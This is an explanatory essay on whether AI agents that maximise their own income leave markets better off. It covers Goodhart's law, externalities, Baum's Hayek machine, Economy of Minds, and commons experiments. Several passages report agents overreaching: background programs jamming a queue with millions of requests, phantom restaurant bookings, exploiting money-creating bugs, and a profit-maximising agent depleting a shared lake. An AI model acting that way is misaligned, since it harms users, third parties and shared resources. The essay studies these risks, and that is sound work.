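# Individual income as a proxy objective in markets of AI agents

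## What do income, Goodhart's law and externality mean in a market of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a general instruction and works out the steps to carry it out. Some agents buy, sell and bid with somebody's money. The easiest way to judge such an agent is to count the money it brings in, so income becomes a proxy, a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of the goal they care about, as exam marks are a proxy for learning. Income has long served as a proxy for human firms too, with mixed results. The question for agents is whether a market full of them, each earning as much as it can, leaves people better off.

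Suppose five AI agents run competing snack shops in one office building. Each agent acts for an owner, the person or firm that keeps its income, and every owner has told its agent only to end the year with as much money in the bank as possible. This example is invented, but it closely resembles a real test. *Vending-Bench 2*, a write-up by the research group Epoch AI, describes a simulation in which one agent runs a vending-machine business for a year. The agent has to manage stock and prices and deal with hostile suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its headline score is the number of dollars in its account on the last day.

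The balance records every payment in and out. Suppose a customer pays $6 for a sandwich, finds it stale and asks for the money back. An agent that refuses ends the day $6 better off than one that pays, and its balance doesn't record the customer's loss. The agent may lose some income later if that customer shops elsewhere next week. But if a number of customers conclude that machine-run shops cheat and start bringing lunch from home, most of the lost trade falls on the other four shops. Buyers' trust is in this case a shared resource, which many agents rely on and each can damage for the rest.

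The balance also leaves out benefits. A customer who would have paid $9 for a fresh sandwich and gets it for $6 is $3 better off, but the account shows only the $6. An agent that truthfully warns a customer about an allergen gives up a sale and may gain nothing. Honesty is then an unpriced quality, meaning that people value it but it does not change what the agent earns. Because the count stops on the last day of the year, the balance also excludes goodwill that would bring customers back in January. Total welfare includes all of this. It is the sum of gains minus losses for everyone the shops affect, including people outside the market, such as the cleaner who picks up the wrappers.

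### How an agent comes to have an income objective

An income objective is an instruction, reward or selection rule under which an agent does better the more money it earns for itself or its owner. The simplest way to create one is to put it in the agent's instructions. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model's instructions included "Your task is to generate profits" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, quotes a more ambitious command that the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

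An owner can easily change an agent's written instructions, for example by adding a line about refunds, but those instructions control the agent only loosely. Developers have already shaped its behaviour with several kinds of training and often with hidden instructions. Hadfield and Koh conclude that although agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A prompt that asks for profit is therefore better evidence of what the owner asked for than of what the agent will do.

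Training can give an agent an income objective even if no instruction mentions money. In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. A pricing program might charge $2.10 for a day, take the day's profit as its reward, try $2.20 the next day, and after thousands of days settle on whichever prices earned the most profit. Customers' losses don't count in this process unless the engineer subtracts them from the reward. Hadfield and Koh compare choosing a reward to writing a contract. Nobody can foresee every situation, so both have gaps, and it is hard to predict what the agent will do in the situations they don't cover.

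Selection favors agents that earn more, even if nobody prompts them to pursue income or rewards them for it in training, because owners switch off the agents that lose money and copy the ones that make it. For example, a market might start with a hundred shop agents, half of which happen to pay refunds readily, when refusing refunds is slightly more profitable. If the owners replace the ten lowest earners each quarter with copies of the ten highest, the agents that pay refunds readily will become rarer, even though nobody asked or trained any agent to refuse.

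A 2023 theoretical model by Ely and Szentes, summarised in an earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's survey, examines an extreme case of selection. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or more machines. Some mutant machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and the market cannot perfectly distinguish them from sound ones. Prices therefore don't keep resources away from the mutants, which take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. The model selects for copying speed rather than income, and present-day agents spread because people choose to run them, so the model illustrates a possible danger more than it predicts what will happen.

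The routes need different fixes. An owner can quickly rewrite a prompt. But if firms keep copying whichever agent earned most, prompts that tell agents to be considerate will disappear along with the agents that had them.

### Goodhart's law, externalities and the rules of a market

A proxy is useful only while it moves with the goal. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". For example, a central bank might notice that spending and the amount of money in circulation rise together, try to control spending by limiting the money, and find that the two no longer move together. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known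 wording in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's version is broader, because it covers any measure and not only statistical regularities, and harsher, because it drops the word "tend".

A car dealer who pays staff for each car they sell will sell more cars, some of them at a loss. In the snack shops, the bank balance was a fair guide to good service as long as the usual way to raise it was to stock what people wanted. An agent that searches thoroughly will also find the other ways to raise it. Several distinct mechanisms can cause a measure to stop tracking its goal like this.

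An externality is an effect of one party's action on others, such as factory smoke, for which the party neither pays nor receives payment. Alfred Marshall developed the concept in the 1890s, and in the 1920s Arthur Pigou argued for a tax on the polluter equal to the damage. Some externalities are beneficial, as when one shop's lights make a dark corridor more pleasant for everyone. An income objective gives an agent no reason to consider either harmful or beneficial externalities, because they don't change its income. This is true even when income is measured accurately. A factory's books can record its owner's profit to the cent without measuring how the factory affects its neighbours.

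An equilibrium is a state in which no agent can raise its own income by changing only its own behaviour. For example, $1.50 is an equilibrium price for cola if all five shops charge it, any shop that charged more would lose its customers, and any shop that charged less would lose money on every can. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. Under certain conditions, chiefly real competition and a price on everything that matters, the equilibrium among self-interested traders is also efficient.

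Where those conditions fail, somebody may try to change the rules, which is called market design. The designer is whoever sets the rules, whether a platform, a regulator or the engineer of an artificial economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. Under the proposed arrangement, one assistant can give way and the other pays it in a special currency for agents, which it can spend later on a request that its user cares about more.

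### Waste and price changes

One trader can cause another a loss without making the economy as a whole worse off. Suppose one shop's agent buys so much cola that the wholesaler raises the price by 10 cents a can, and the other four shops still buy 1,000 cans between them. Those shops lose $100 on those cans and the wholesaler gains $100, so total welfare is unchanged. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, or more plainly a price effect.

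Now suppose the same agent sends the wholesaler's server thousands of price queries a day. This saves its owner $5 but slows down orders from the other four shops, costing each of them $3. Together they lose $12, which is $7 more than the owner gains. Nobody receives that $7, so this externality is wasteful.

The distinction is less clear when a price change also alters what people buy. Suppose a sandwich costs the shop $2 to make and a customer values it at $5. At a price of $4, the shop gains $2 and the customer gains $1, for a total of $3. At $4.80, the shop gains $2.80 and the customer gains 20 cents, so the total is still $3. At $5.50, the customer doesn't buy the sandwich, and the whole $3 is lost. Collusion, conduct by which sellers hold prices above the competitive level with or without an explicit agreement, is hard to assess because part of what buyers lose becomes sellers' profit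 and the rest goes to no one. If agents raised prices by a tenth, we would still need to know how many sales did not happen to work out how much value was lost.

Even a pure transfer can do damage if the loser can't easily absorb the loss. A hundred dollars may make little difference to a wholesaler, but losing it may force a small shop that cannot borrow to close. Adding up gains and losses in dollars also treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which few people believe.

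Price effects sometimes favour buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which shopping agents that imperfectly reflect their users' wishes lower market prices, which can leave consumers better off despite the mistaken purchases. Sellers lose what consumers save through lower prices, so total welfare need not rise.

### Who loses when things go wrong

An agent can fail its own owner when its instructions leave out part of what the owner wants. Someone who asks for profit usually also wants to stay within the law and protect the business's reputation, but doesn't say so because it seems obvious. Similarly, shoppers can't list every preference in advance, so an agent may buy things they would not have picked. Sometimes a third party, such as the agent's provider, also has an interest in the purchase. Meta's personal agent, Muse, is free to use, and *AI Is Supposed to be the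 Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company hopes to cover its running costs from transaction fees at online checkouts. If Meta ever trained Muse to bring in more fees, the agent could do well by that measure while its user bought useless things.

Even if every agent serves its owner perfectly, owners can still harm each other. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain with one another. A bargainer who is in no hurry to agree tends to get better terms, so each owner has reason to choose a stubborn agent. If both owners do this, deals that would have helped both may fall through. Employers cannot pick a human negotiator's preferences at will, which limits the problem in practice. The limits are looser for software, and Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of a "race to the bottom" that destroys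 the gains the parties were bargaining over.

Agents and their owners can also prosper together at the expense of other people. If five shops all settle on $5.50 for a sandwich, all five owners may be pleased, but the office workers have to pay that price or go without. Even people who never deal with an agent can lose. Tomašev and colleagues call an agent economy permeable to the extent that it and the human economy around it affect each other, and they worry that a crisis could begin among agents and spread. Separate currencies and other barriers might partly contain such a crisis. They concede that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, and they add that no single actor controls how permeable the boundary is.

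These conflicts require different evidence. A trial with one agent and one owner can show whether the agent does what the owner wanted, but not what happens when a thousand such agents interact. Making agents more obedient to their owners resolves the conflict between agent and owner but may not help anyone else.

### How far agents already trade

The answer depends on what counts as an agent. Narrow programs have traded for years. Hadfield and Koh note that algorithms already set prices on digital platforms, and Tomašev and colleagues point to programs that trade shares in fractions of a second.

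Shopping agents that use language models are much newer, and their share of trade is tiny. According to the payments company Stripe, AI agents placed $20 million in orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 (Landymore, citing *The New York Times*). Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same weekend in 2025, which would put the agents' share at about 0.05%.

Growth has still been fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on the fraud-prevention firm's own merchant network, reports that agents' orders over roughly the same days were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for a direct purchase. Forter has a commercial interest in the subject, and agents' orders could still be few if the 2025 level was very low, so Stripe's dollar total is the better guide to present size.

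Shops have started accepting AI agents faster than shoppers have started using them. Stripe says Muse can check out instantly at more than a million businesses. But Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that while 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Agents also trade over blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, cites a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million agent payments on one blockchain, Base. The count is a poor guide to the value of these payments, since a payment can be a fraction of a cent.

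Shopping agents of this kind mostly buy, so they have an income objective only if saving money counts as earning it. Agents that run a whole shop are much rarer. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines, in the offices of AI companies and firms close to the industry, where agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people help with restocking for a fee. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless someone intervenes, a vast agent economy will emerge unplanned, with few barriers between it and the rest of the economy. Agent trade in 2026 is consistent with the start of such an economy but is much too small to confirm the prediction.

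## When does the pursuit of individual income serve the whole economy?

An agent that runs a snack shop purely for profit still does a lot of good for its customers. If the sandwiches sell out by noon while the yogurt spoils in the fridge, the agent can earn more by ordering more sandwiches and less yogurt, which the office workers would also prefer. Nobody has to survey them or instruct the agent to be helpful. If a bad harvest makes lettuce expensive, the agent raises the price of salads, and the customers who care least about salad have a reason to pick something else.

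The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the main function of prices is to let people act on knowledge they don't have. The knowledge an economy needs, such as who wants what and which supplier has a surplus, is scattered among many people, and no central office could collect it all. Traders make use of it when they respond to prices. This is a strong argument for giving agents an income objective. An engineer can't write down everything customers want, but can tell an agent to earn money and let customers' spending guide it. This works only if agents earn money by doing things people want, and economists have worked out in some detail what that requires.

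### The first welfare theorem

The standard result is the first welfare theorem. Suppose a market has reached a competitive equilibrium, meaning that everyone has made the best choice open to them at the going prices, and people buy exactly as much of each good as others sell. Then, under certain conditions, no other arrangement could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for economies with AI agents. Its main conditions are:

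- There is a market for everything people value. Otherwise agents have no reason to supply things they can't charge for, such as an honest warning about an allergen.
- There are no externalities. Otherwise an agent has no reason to stop flooding the wholesaler's server with queries that slow down the other shops.
- Nobody has power over prices. Otherwise a seller may earn more by raising its price, even if some customers who would gladly have covered its costs go without.
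- Buyers and sellers have adequate information. Otherwise people buy stale sandwiches that they would have refused if they had known, and the shops that sell them prosper.

The proof starts by supposing that some other arrangement would be better for one office worker, Ana, and worse for nobody. Ana's new basket of goods must cost more than she could afford at current prices, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have had something they liked better for the same money. This step assumes that people always want a little more of something. So the new baskets cost more in total than the old ones. But the firms were already maximising profit, so they had chosen the most valuable output they could produce at those prices. The economy can't produce the extra value, so the better arrangement is impossible.

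The proof requires firms to pursue income, but buyers choose whatever they like best within a budget. Income is therefore a natural objective for an agent that runs a shop but a poor one for a shopping agent, which would buy nothing if its only goal were to save money.

Perrier uses "delegate" for an AI system that chooses on its owner's behalf, and defines divergence as the delegate's objective minus the owner's welfare. If the delegate passes the job to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the final divergence is the sum of the divergences introduced at each step. Perrier's version of the theorem holds only if the owner's budget includes the cost of this divergence. This condition is hard to meet, because an owner who could measure the divergence accurately would probably fix the agent.

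Even if every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that an equilibrium is Pareto efficient. An outcome in which one person owns everything can be Pareto efficient, because any change would make that person worse off. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a market ever reaches equilibrium. Ordinary markets don't come close to meeting the conditions, so the theorem is most useful as a checklist of what might make a market inefficient. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, the equilibrium is generally inefficient, so that even a government that knows no more than the traders could find improvements that hurt nobody.

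### The Hayek machine

An engineer who builds an economy from scratch can try to make the conditions hold. Caton (2025) notes in *Hayek and the Machines* that Miller and Drexler drew on Hayek's work in 1988 to create markets in which programs compete for computing resources. The computer scientist Eric Baum later used a market as a way for a machine to learn. He called the result the Hayek machine in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996).

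Its main test was a puzzle called Blocks World. The machine is given four stacks of coloured blocks and must copy the colours of the first stack onto the second by moving blocks among the last three, then declare that it has finished. It receives a reward only if the copy is right. Copying a tall stack can take thousands of moves, so it is hard to work out which ones deserve credit for the success.

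The Hayek machine leaves this problem to a population of small programs, each with its own money. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe the procedure:

1. Each agent works out where its own moves would lead from the current position and estimates what the new position would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
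2. The highest bidder wins the right to act and pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction. The first winner has no predecessor and pays the house, an account outside the economy.
3. The winner makes its moves. A new auction follows, and the next winner pays it in turn.
4. The last agent to act collects the reward, if there is one.
5. The machine removes agents whose money has fallen below their starting capital. Rich agents create slightly altered copies of themselves, supply the copies' starting capital and take about a tenth of their profits.

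Suppose agent A pays the house 2 for the right to act first. B then pays A 5, and C pays B 8, finishes the puzzle and collects a reward of 10. A and B have each made 3 and C has made 2. Their profits add up to 8, which is the reward minus the 2 paid to the house. In general, if the bids are b₁, b₂, …, bₙ and the reward is R, each agent except the last makes the next bid minus its own, and the last makes R − bₙ. The payments between agents cancel in the sum, so the total profit is R − b₁.

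A and B never collect the reward themselves, but they earn money by leaving the puzzle in a position that another agent will pay for. If B left the blocks in a mess that would take C a lot of work to fix, C would bid perhaps 4 instead of 8, and B would lose 1 instead of making 3. In most settings the harm B does to later agents would be an externality, but here it lowers the price B receives.

Now suppose a newcomer, D, can do C's job well enough to collect 12. D can outbid C with 9 and still make 3, and B gets 1 more than before. An agent that bids 9 and then botches the job loses 9 and soon goes broke. An agent exactly as good as C could also bid 9 and make 1 without improving anything, but such competition pushes the last bid up towards 10. Once bids are close to what each position is worth, a newcomer can make money only by bringing more reward into the system.

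Baum and Durdanovic give a real chain from Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide toy cars around a crowded grid to let one car out. The first agent bid 6.749, and the next three bid 7.369, 9.208 and 13.741. The reward was 13. So the first three agents made about 0.62, 1.84 and 4.53, while the last overbid and lost 0.74, although it was making money on other puzzles. Together the four agents made 6.25, which is again the reward minus the first bid.

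The machine solved Blocks World puzzles with 100-block stacks almost every time, and in its best run it solved almost 90% of those with 200 blocks. Competing methods at the time could solve puzzles with eight blocks at most. These runs used a built-in function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, the machine still solved puzzles with stacks of about 50 blocks.

### Why every agent needs property rights

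Baum thought the rules of the machine mattered more than the cleverness of the agents. In a 1998 manifesto, discussed in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), he described a result "analogous to the First Theorem of Welfare Economics" and warned of catastrophic failures in systems that lack the right structure. The two most important rules are that everything must have an owner who can refuse to sell it, and that money must be conserved, so that whatever one agent pays, another receives. If either rule is broken, Baum and Durdanovic argue, agents can "earn money while harming the system".

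In John Holland's design, which preceded the Hayek machine, many agents were active at once and shared the reward, so an agent could profit simply by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action had made success less likely. In the Hayek machine, one agent at a time owns the whole puzzle, so it is always clear which agent should be paid.

Baum and Durdanovic also ran their system with its rules broken. When they let the system create money, in some cases through bugs, the agents exploited the new source and stopped cooperating on puzzles. When a high tax drained money out, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. In other runs, they replaced the auction with a lottery in which a higher bid only improved an agent's chances. In the auction, the owner of the puzzle can keep it by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself. In the lottery,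 the owner could lose the puzzle to a low bidder with a bad plan. The lottery runs never solved a puzzle of more than six blocks. They were otherwise identical to the successful runs, which is good evidence that the rules matter.

It is less clear how easily others can get such an economy to work. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber tried to rebuild a later version of the machine, and wrote in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001) that making it stable "still seems to remain an art". The system reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts when they supplied five agents that together could solve any Blocks World puzzle, but it typically got stuck at stacks of five when it had to discover its own agents. They had changed several details, such as paying a fixed reward of 100 whatever the size of the puzzle, so their failure doesn't show that Baum's results were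 wrong. But it suggests that sound property rights are not enough by themselves.

Their version did solve a small maze in which two spots look identical but require opposite turns. Some agents only set a one-bit memory so that later agents could tell the two spots apart, and the market paid them for it. By the end, competition had pushed every agent's bid to about 100, the full reward, leaving almost no profit.

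### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) revived Baum's design with agents based on language models, which start out far more capable than his agents, which began as random code. Each agent consists of two prompts for the same fixed model, one describing when to act and the other what to do. As in the Hayek machine, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the previous actor, the first bid goes to the house, and the agent that finishes the task collects the reward. Agents also pay periodic rent, and the system replaces those that run out of money with altered copies of the richest agents or corrected versions of the failed ones.

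The first time an agent is eligible to act, it receives a bid a small increment above its highest rival's, and it keeps that bid permanently instead of estimating what each position is worth. It is therefore certain to win once and show what it can do. An agent goes broke if its bid is more than it earns by acting. If its bid is lower, it grows rich, and its altered copies enter at slightly higher bids. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up within one increment of what the best available agent can earn, provided that the same situations keep recurring, payoffs don't drift and good newcomers keep appearing. They also tried letting the language model choose the bids, but the fixed rule worked better.

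The mathematics experiment used MATH, a set of competition problems. The starting agents were planners, executors and verifiers, each limited to such short answers that none could solve a whole problem. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, the group's accuracy rose from 15.9% before training to an average of 43.9% after it, and to 57.0% in the best run. A complete agent, a single copy of the same model without these limits, scores 51.9%, which is better than the group's average but worse than its best run.

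Qi and colleagues then changed the amounts of rent and reward, and in a separate task on financial research they removed parts of the economy altogether:

| Task | Version | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Unaltered economy | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| MATH | Rent ten times higher | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| MATH | Reward cut to a fifth | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| MATH | Reward four times higher | 40.9% | 47.0% |
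| MATH | One complete agent | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Financial research | Unaltered economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Financial research | No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Financial research | No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Financial research | No altered copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Financial research | One complete agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |

They conclude from the MATH tests that the economy depends on a balance between reward, rent and survival. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Changing the amounts lowered the average by two to five points, which is small next to the 13-point gap between the average and the best run of the unaltered system. The financial tests are more informative. Removing the auctions lowered scores by only 4.5 points on average, while removing either way of producing new agents lowered them by 19 or more. Most of the improvement seems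 to have come from selection. The effects of selection and the auctions are hard to separate, though, because in the full system the payments determine which agents are rich enough to copy.

The most convincing evidence that income is a useful guide comes from a different task, chip design. The agents looked for ways to run 24 image-recognition computations on a chip with the least energy and delay, and the economy paid them only when they broke a record. The group reached an average score of 39.3, where lower is better, against 43.1 for a complete agent using the same model and 80.2 for a specialised design program. Its best solutions repeatedly used a layout that engineers already know to be effective, although nobody had put it in the prompts or offered a reward for using it.

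### One reward from one designer

Individual income is a good guide in both artificial economies because all the agents' earnings ultimately come from a single reward, and one designer decides what that reward is for. The agents' total income is the reward minus the first bid and any rent or tax, so they can't all grow richer unless they bring in more reward.

Money in an open market comes from many buyers, who want different things and often don't know what they are getting. The five snack shops' combined profit would mix money they earned by pleasing customers with money they kept by refusing refunds. The shops also act at the same time, and they all rely on buyers' trust, which none of them owns, so none can charge the others for damaging it. To copy Baum's arrangement, somebody would have to auction the entire office building to one agent at a time. Paying each agent according to its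 effect on total welfare is a more practical way to try to restore the link between income and the common good.

Bankruptcy is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Qi and colleagues prove that their economy eventually removes malicious agents, but they define a malicious agent as one that bids more than it earns by acting, so an agent that profits from doing harm can survive. A cartel can survive too, as long as it doesn't lose money in its dealings with everyone else, because payments between its members cancel out. Five snack shops that all charged $5.50 for a sandwich could easily meet that condition. Qi and colleagues accept that a cartel might even become a monopoly.

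Even inside an artificial economy, income is only as good a guide as the reward. None of the tests on rent and reward changed what the agents were paid for. Quadrupling the reward for a correct answer makes successful agents richer, but they still have to get the answer right. MATH problems have known answers and the chip designs ran in a simulator, so agents in those tasks could not easily earn money without doing the work. Many jobs that people would like to give agents have no answer key, and if the designer pays for whatever looks right, selection may favour wrong answers that take little effort to produce.

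## How can each agent succeed at earning while the group ends up poorer?

The Hayek machine made agents pay for any problems they left for others, but shop agents usually pay nothing for slowing down a shared server. A small invented model shows how much income a group can lose this way.

### Five agents and one shared service

Suppose five agents send requests to a service that finds goods for them to resell. The service slows down as it gets more requests, and a late answer is worth less, so each request earns 120 minus the total number of requests. Each request therefore earns 110 if the agents send 10 in total, but only 10 if they send 110.

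The group's income is the number of requests, X, times the income from each one, 120 − X. These two numbers always add up to 120, so their product is largest when they are equal. The group therefore earns the most, 3,600, when it sends 60 requests that earn 60 each. If the agents share the requests evenly, each sends 12 and earns 720.

If one agent sends a 13th request, every request earns 59 instead of 60. That agent makes 13 × 59 = 767, 47 more than before. The other four lose 12 each, or 48 in all, so the group is 1 worse off. The agent has no reason to avoid this, because other owners bear the loss of 48. A corrective tax would charge the agent for that loss.

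The agent earns the most by sending 24 extra requests rather than one. While the others send 48 requests between them, an agent that sends x requests earns x × (72 − x), which is largest when x is 36. The total is then 84 requests, and each one earns 36. The agent's income rises from 720 to 1,296, while the income of the other four, still sending 12 requests each, falls to 432 each. The group's income drops to 3,024 because the agent gains 576 and the others lose a total of 1,152.

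The other four have no reason to stay at 12 if they also have an income objective. If the rest of the group sends S requests, an agent makes the most by sending half of what is left, (120 − S)/2. In equilibrium, all five agents do this at once. If each sends x requests, then x = (120 − 4x)/2, so x is 20. The group sends 100 requests, each request earns 20, and each agent makes 400. An agent that sent 21 would make 21 × 19 = 399, and one that sent 19 would make 19 × 21 = 399, so no agent can gain by changing alone.

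Together the agents now make 2,000 instead of 3,600, and each is poorer than when they all sent 12 requests. Yet an owner who checked their own agent would find nothing to correct, because it would have earned less by sending any other number of requests.

The same steps work for any number of agents n. Each agent sends x = (120 − (n − 1)x)/2 requests, which gives x = 120/(n + 1). Each request also earns 120/(n + 1), so each agent makes 14,400/(n + 1)² and the group makes 14,400n/(n + 1)².

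| Number of agents | Requests per agent | Income per agent | Group income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 20 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 119 | 1,190 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 141 |

The group's income is always less than 14,400/n, so it tends to zero as the number of agents, n, grows. The service could still earn 3,600 however many agents there are. A single agent would bear all of the slowdown that its next request causes, so it would stop at 60 requests. But an agent with a hundredth of the requests bears only about a hundredth of the slowdown from its next request, so it has little reason to hold back.

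This is the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each gain by using more of it and together ruin it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the name famous in a 1968 essay, but the economics is older, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) points out. In 1954 H. Scott Gordon showed that when anyone may fish the same waters, competition uses up the surplus that the fishery could have produced. Elinor Ostrom described communities that avoided this by watching each other's use of shared resources and punishing offenders, mildly at first and then more severely. The five agents in the model have no such arrangements.

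### Copying the highest earner

The equilibrium assumes that each owner compares what its agent earns with what that agent could have earned. Owners who choose agents by their results are more likely to compare one agent's earnings with another's, which leaves the group even poorer.

Suppose each of the five agents sends 20 requests and makes 400. If one of them goes up to 24, the total rises to 104 and each request earns 16. That agent now makes only 384, but the other four make 320 each, so it has the highest income in the group. If the other owners copy it, the agents send 120 requests in total and earn nothing. As long as requests earn anything, the agent that sends the most will have the highest income, even if its own extra requests have made it poorer.

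In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of copying. They asked three language models to write strategies for games about shared resources and turn them into code. Some instructions asked for attitudes such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and others for attitudes such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". Each of 512 simulated users then picked a model and an attitude for their agents. From time to time, each user looked at another user at random, and the more that user's choice had earned, the more likely they were to copy it. In larger groups, the population ended up mostly selfish, with low total welfare.

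One of the simulated games suggests why group size matters. Each player can keep 1 or pay it into a pot, which is doubled and split equally. In a group of 4, a player who pays in gets back half of its own payment. In a group of 64 it gets back only about 3%, even though everyone would still be better off if everyone paid. The simulation doesn't predict how fast real users would switch prompts, and they may care about things besides payoffs. But it supports the worry that copying the top earners' prompts eliminates considerate ones.

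### Where the lost income goes

In the shared-service model, the lost income is wasted because nobody receives it. The same formula could also describe five farmers who grow tomatoes at no cost and sell them at a price of 120 minus the total crop, a case of what economists call Cournot competition. If the farmers bring 100 tomatoes to market instead of 60, their combined income falls from 3,600 to 2,000, just as the agents' did. But buyers get more tomatoes and pay 20 for each instead of 60, so their gains rise from 1,800 to 5,000. Total welfare rises from 5,400 to 7,000. A fall in agents' combined income therefore doesn't by itself show that total welfare has fallen.

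A rise in combined income can be just as misleading, because it leaves out losses to other people. Suppose a shop's agent and a courier's agent arrange night deliveries. Each delivery leaves their owners 10 better off together, but the noise leaves the neighbours 15 worse off. After 100 deliveries, the owners have gained 1,000 and the neighbours have lost 1,500, so total welfare is 500 lower.

Both cases involve externalities, which Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the usual cause of a tragedy of the commons. But it matters a great deal whether the people harmed are also the agents' owners. In the shared-service model, the owners bear the harm, so they can find it in their own accounts. They would all gain by agreeing to send 12 requests each, and a firm that bought all five agents would cut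 their total to 60 to increase its own profit. In the delivery example, the harm falls on other people. The owners' accounts contain only gains, and a merger between the shop and the courier would not stop any deliveries.

Competition between agents can hurt both their own users and outsiders. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although each system has done well by its own measure. Some of the losers are users of the reservation systems, who might support a truce. Others are restaurants and diners whom a truce among the three systems might not protect.

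### A jammed queue

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes close to the shared-service model. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system that could handle limited traffic. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly wrote small background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

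That is about 20,500 requests for every accepted job. An agent that sends requests more often than the others may get its jobs in sooner, so each has a reason to speed up, but once they all do, the extra traffic helps none of them. The figure comes from a single run, and it measures wasted requests rather than lost jobs, since the queue would have had a limit even with less traffic. As in most experiments on this subject, the agents were trying to get jobs done rather than earn money, but the incentive has the same form because each agent gains from its own requests and shares the congestion with everybody.

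Similar things have happened outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues mention the web crawlers that AI companies use to download pages as training data. Traffic from these crawlers took down some small code-hosting sites, although nobody meant to attack them.

### GovSim and the empty lake

In the shared-service model, the agents can start afresh the next day, but fish stocks and customers' trust don't recover so easily. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation for studying such resources. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the agents catch 10 tons each from a full lake, 50 tons remain and the lake is full again the next month. If they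 leave less than 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good.

A careful group can catch 120 tons per agent over the game's twelve months. Most of the 15 language models Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 did far worse. Groups of the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing for the full year in 53.3% of runs across the lake scenario and two similar ones about sheep and pollution. With many of the smaller models, the resource never lasted past the first month.

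In the test most relevant to income objectives, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into sustainable habits before a fifth agent joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% (8 of 15 runs) to 33.3% (5 of 15), and the average catch per agent fell from 66.0 tons to 34.8. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. Fifteen runs are too few to say much about survival, but the fall in the catch is large.

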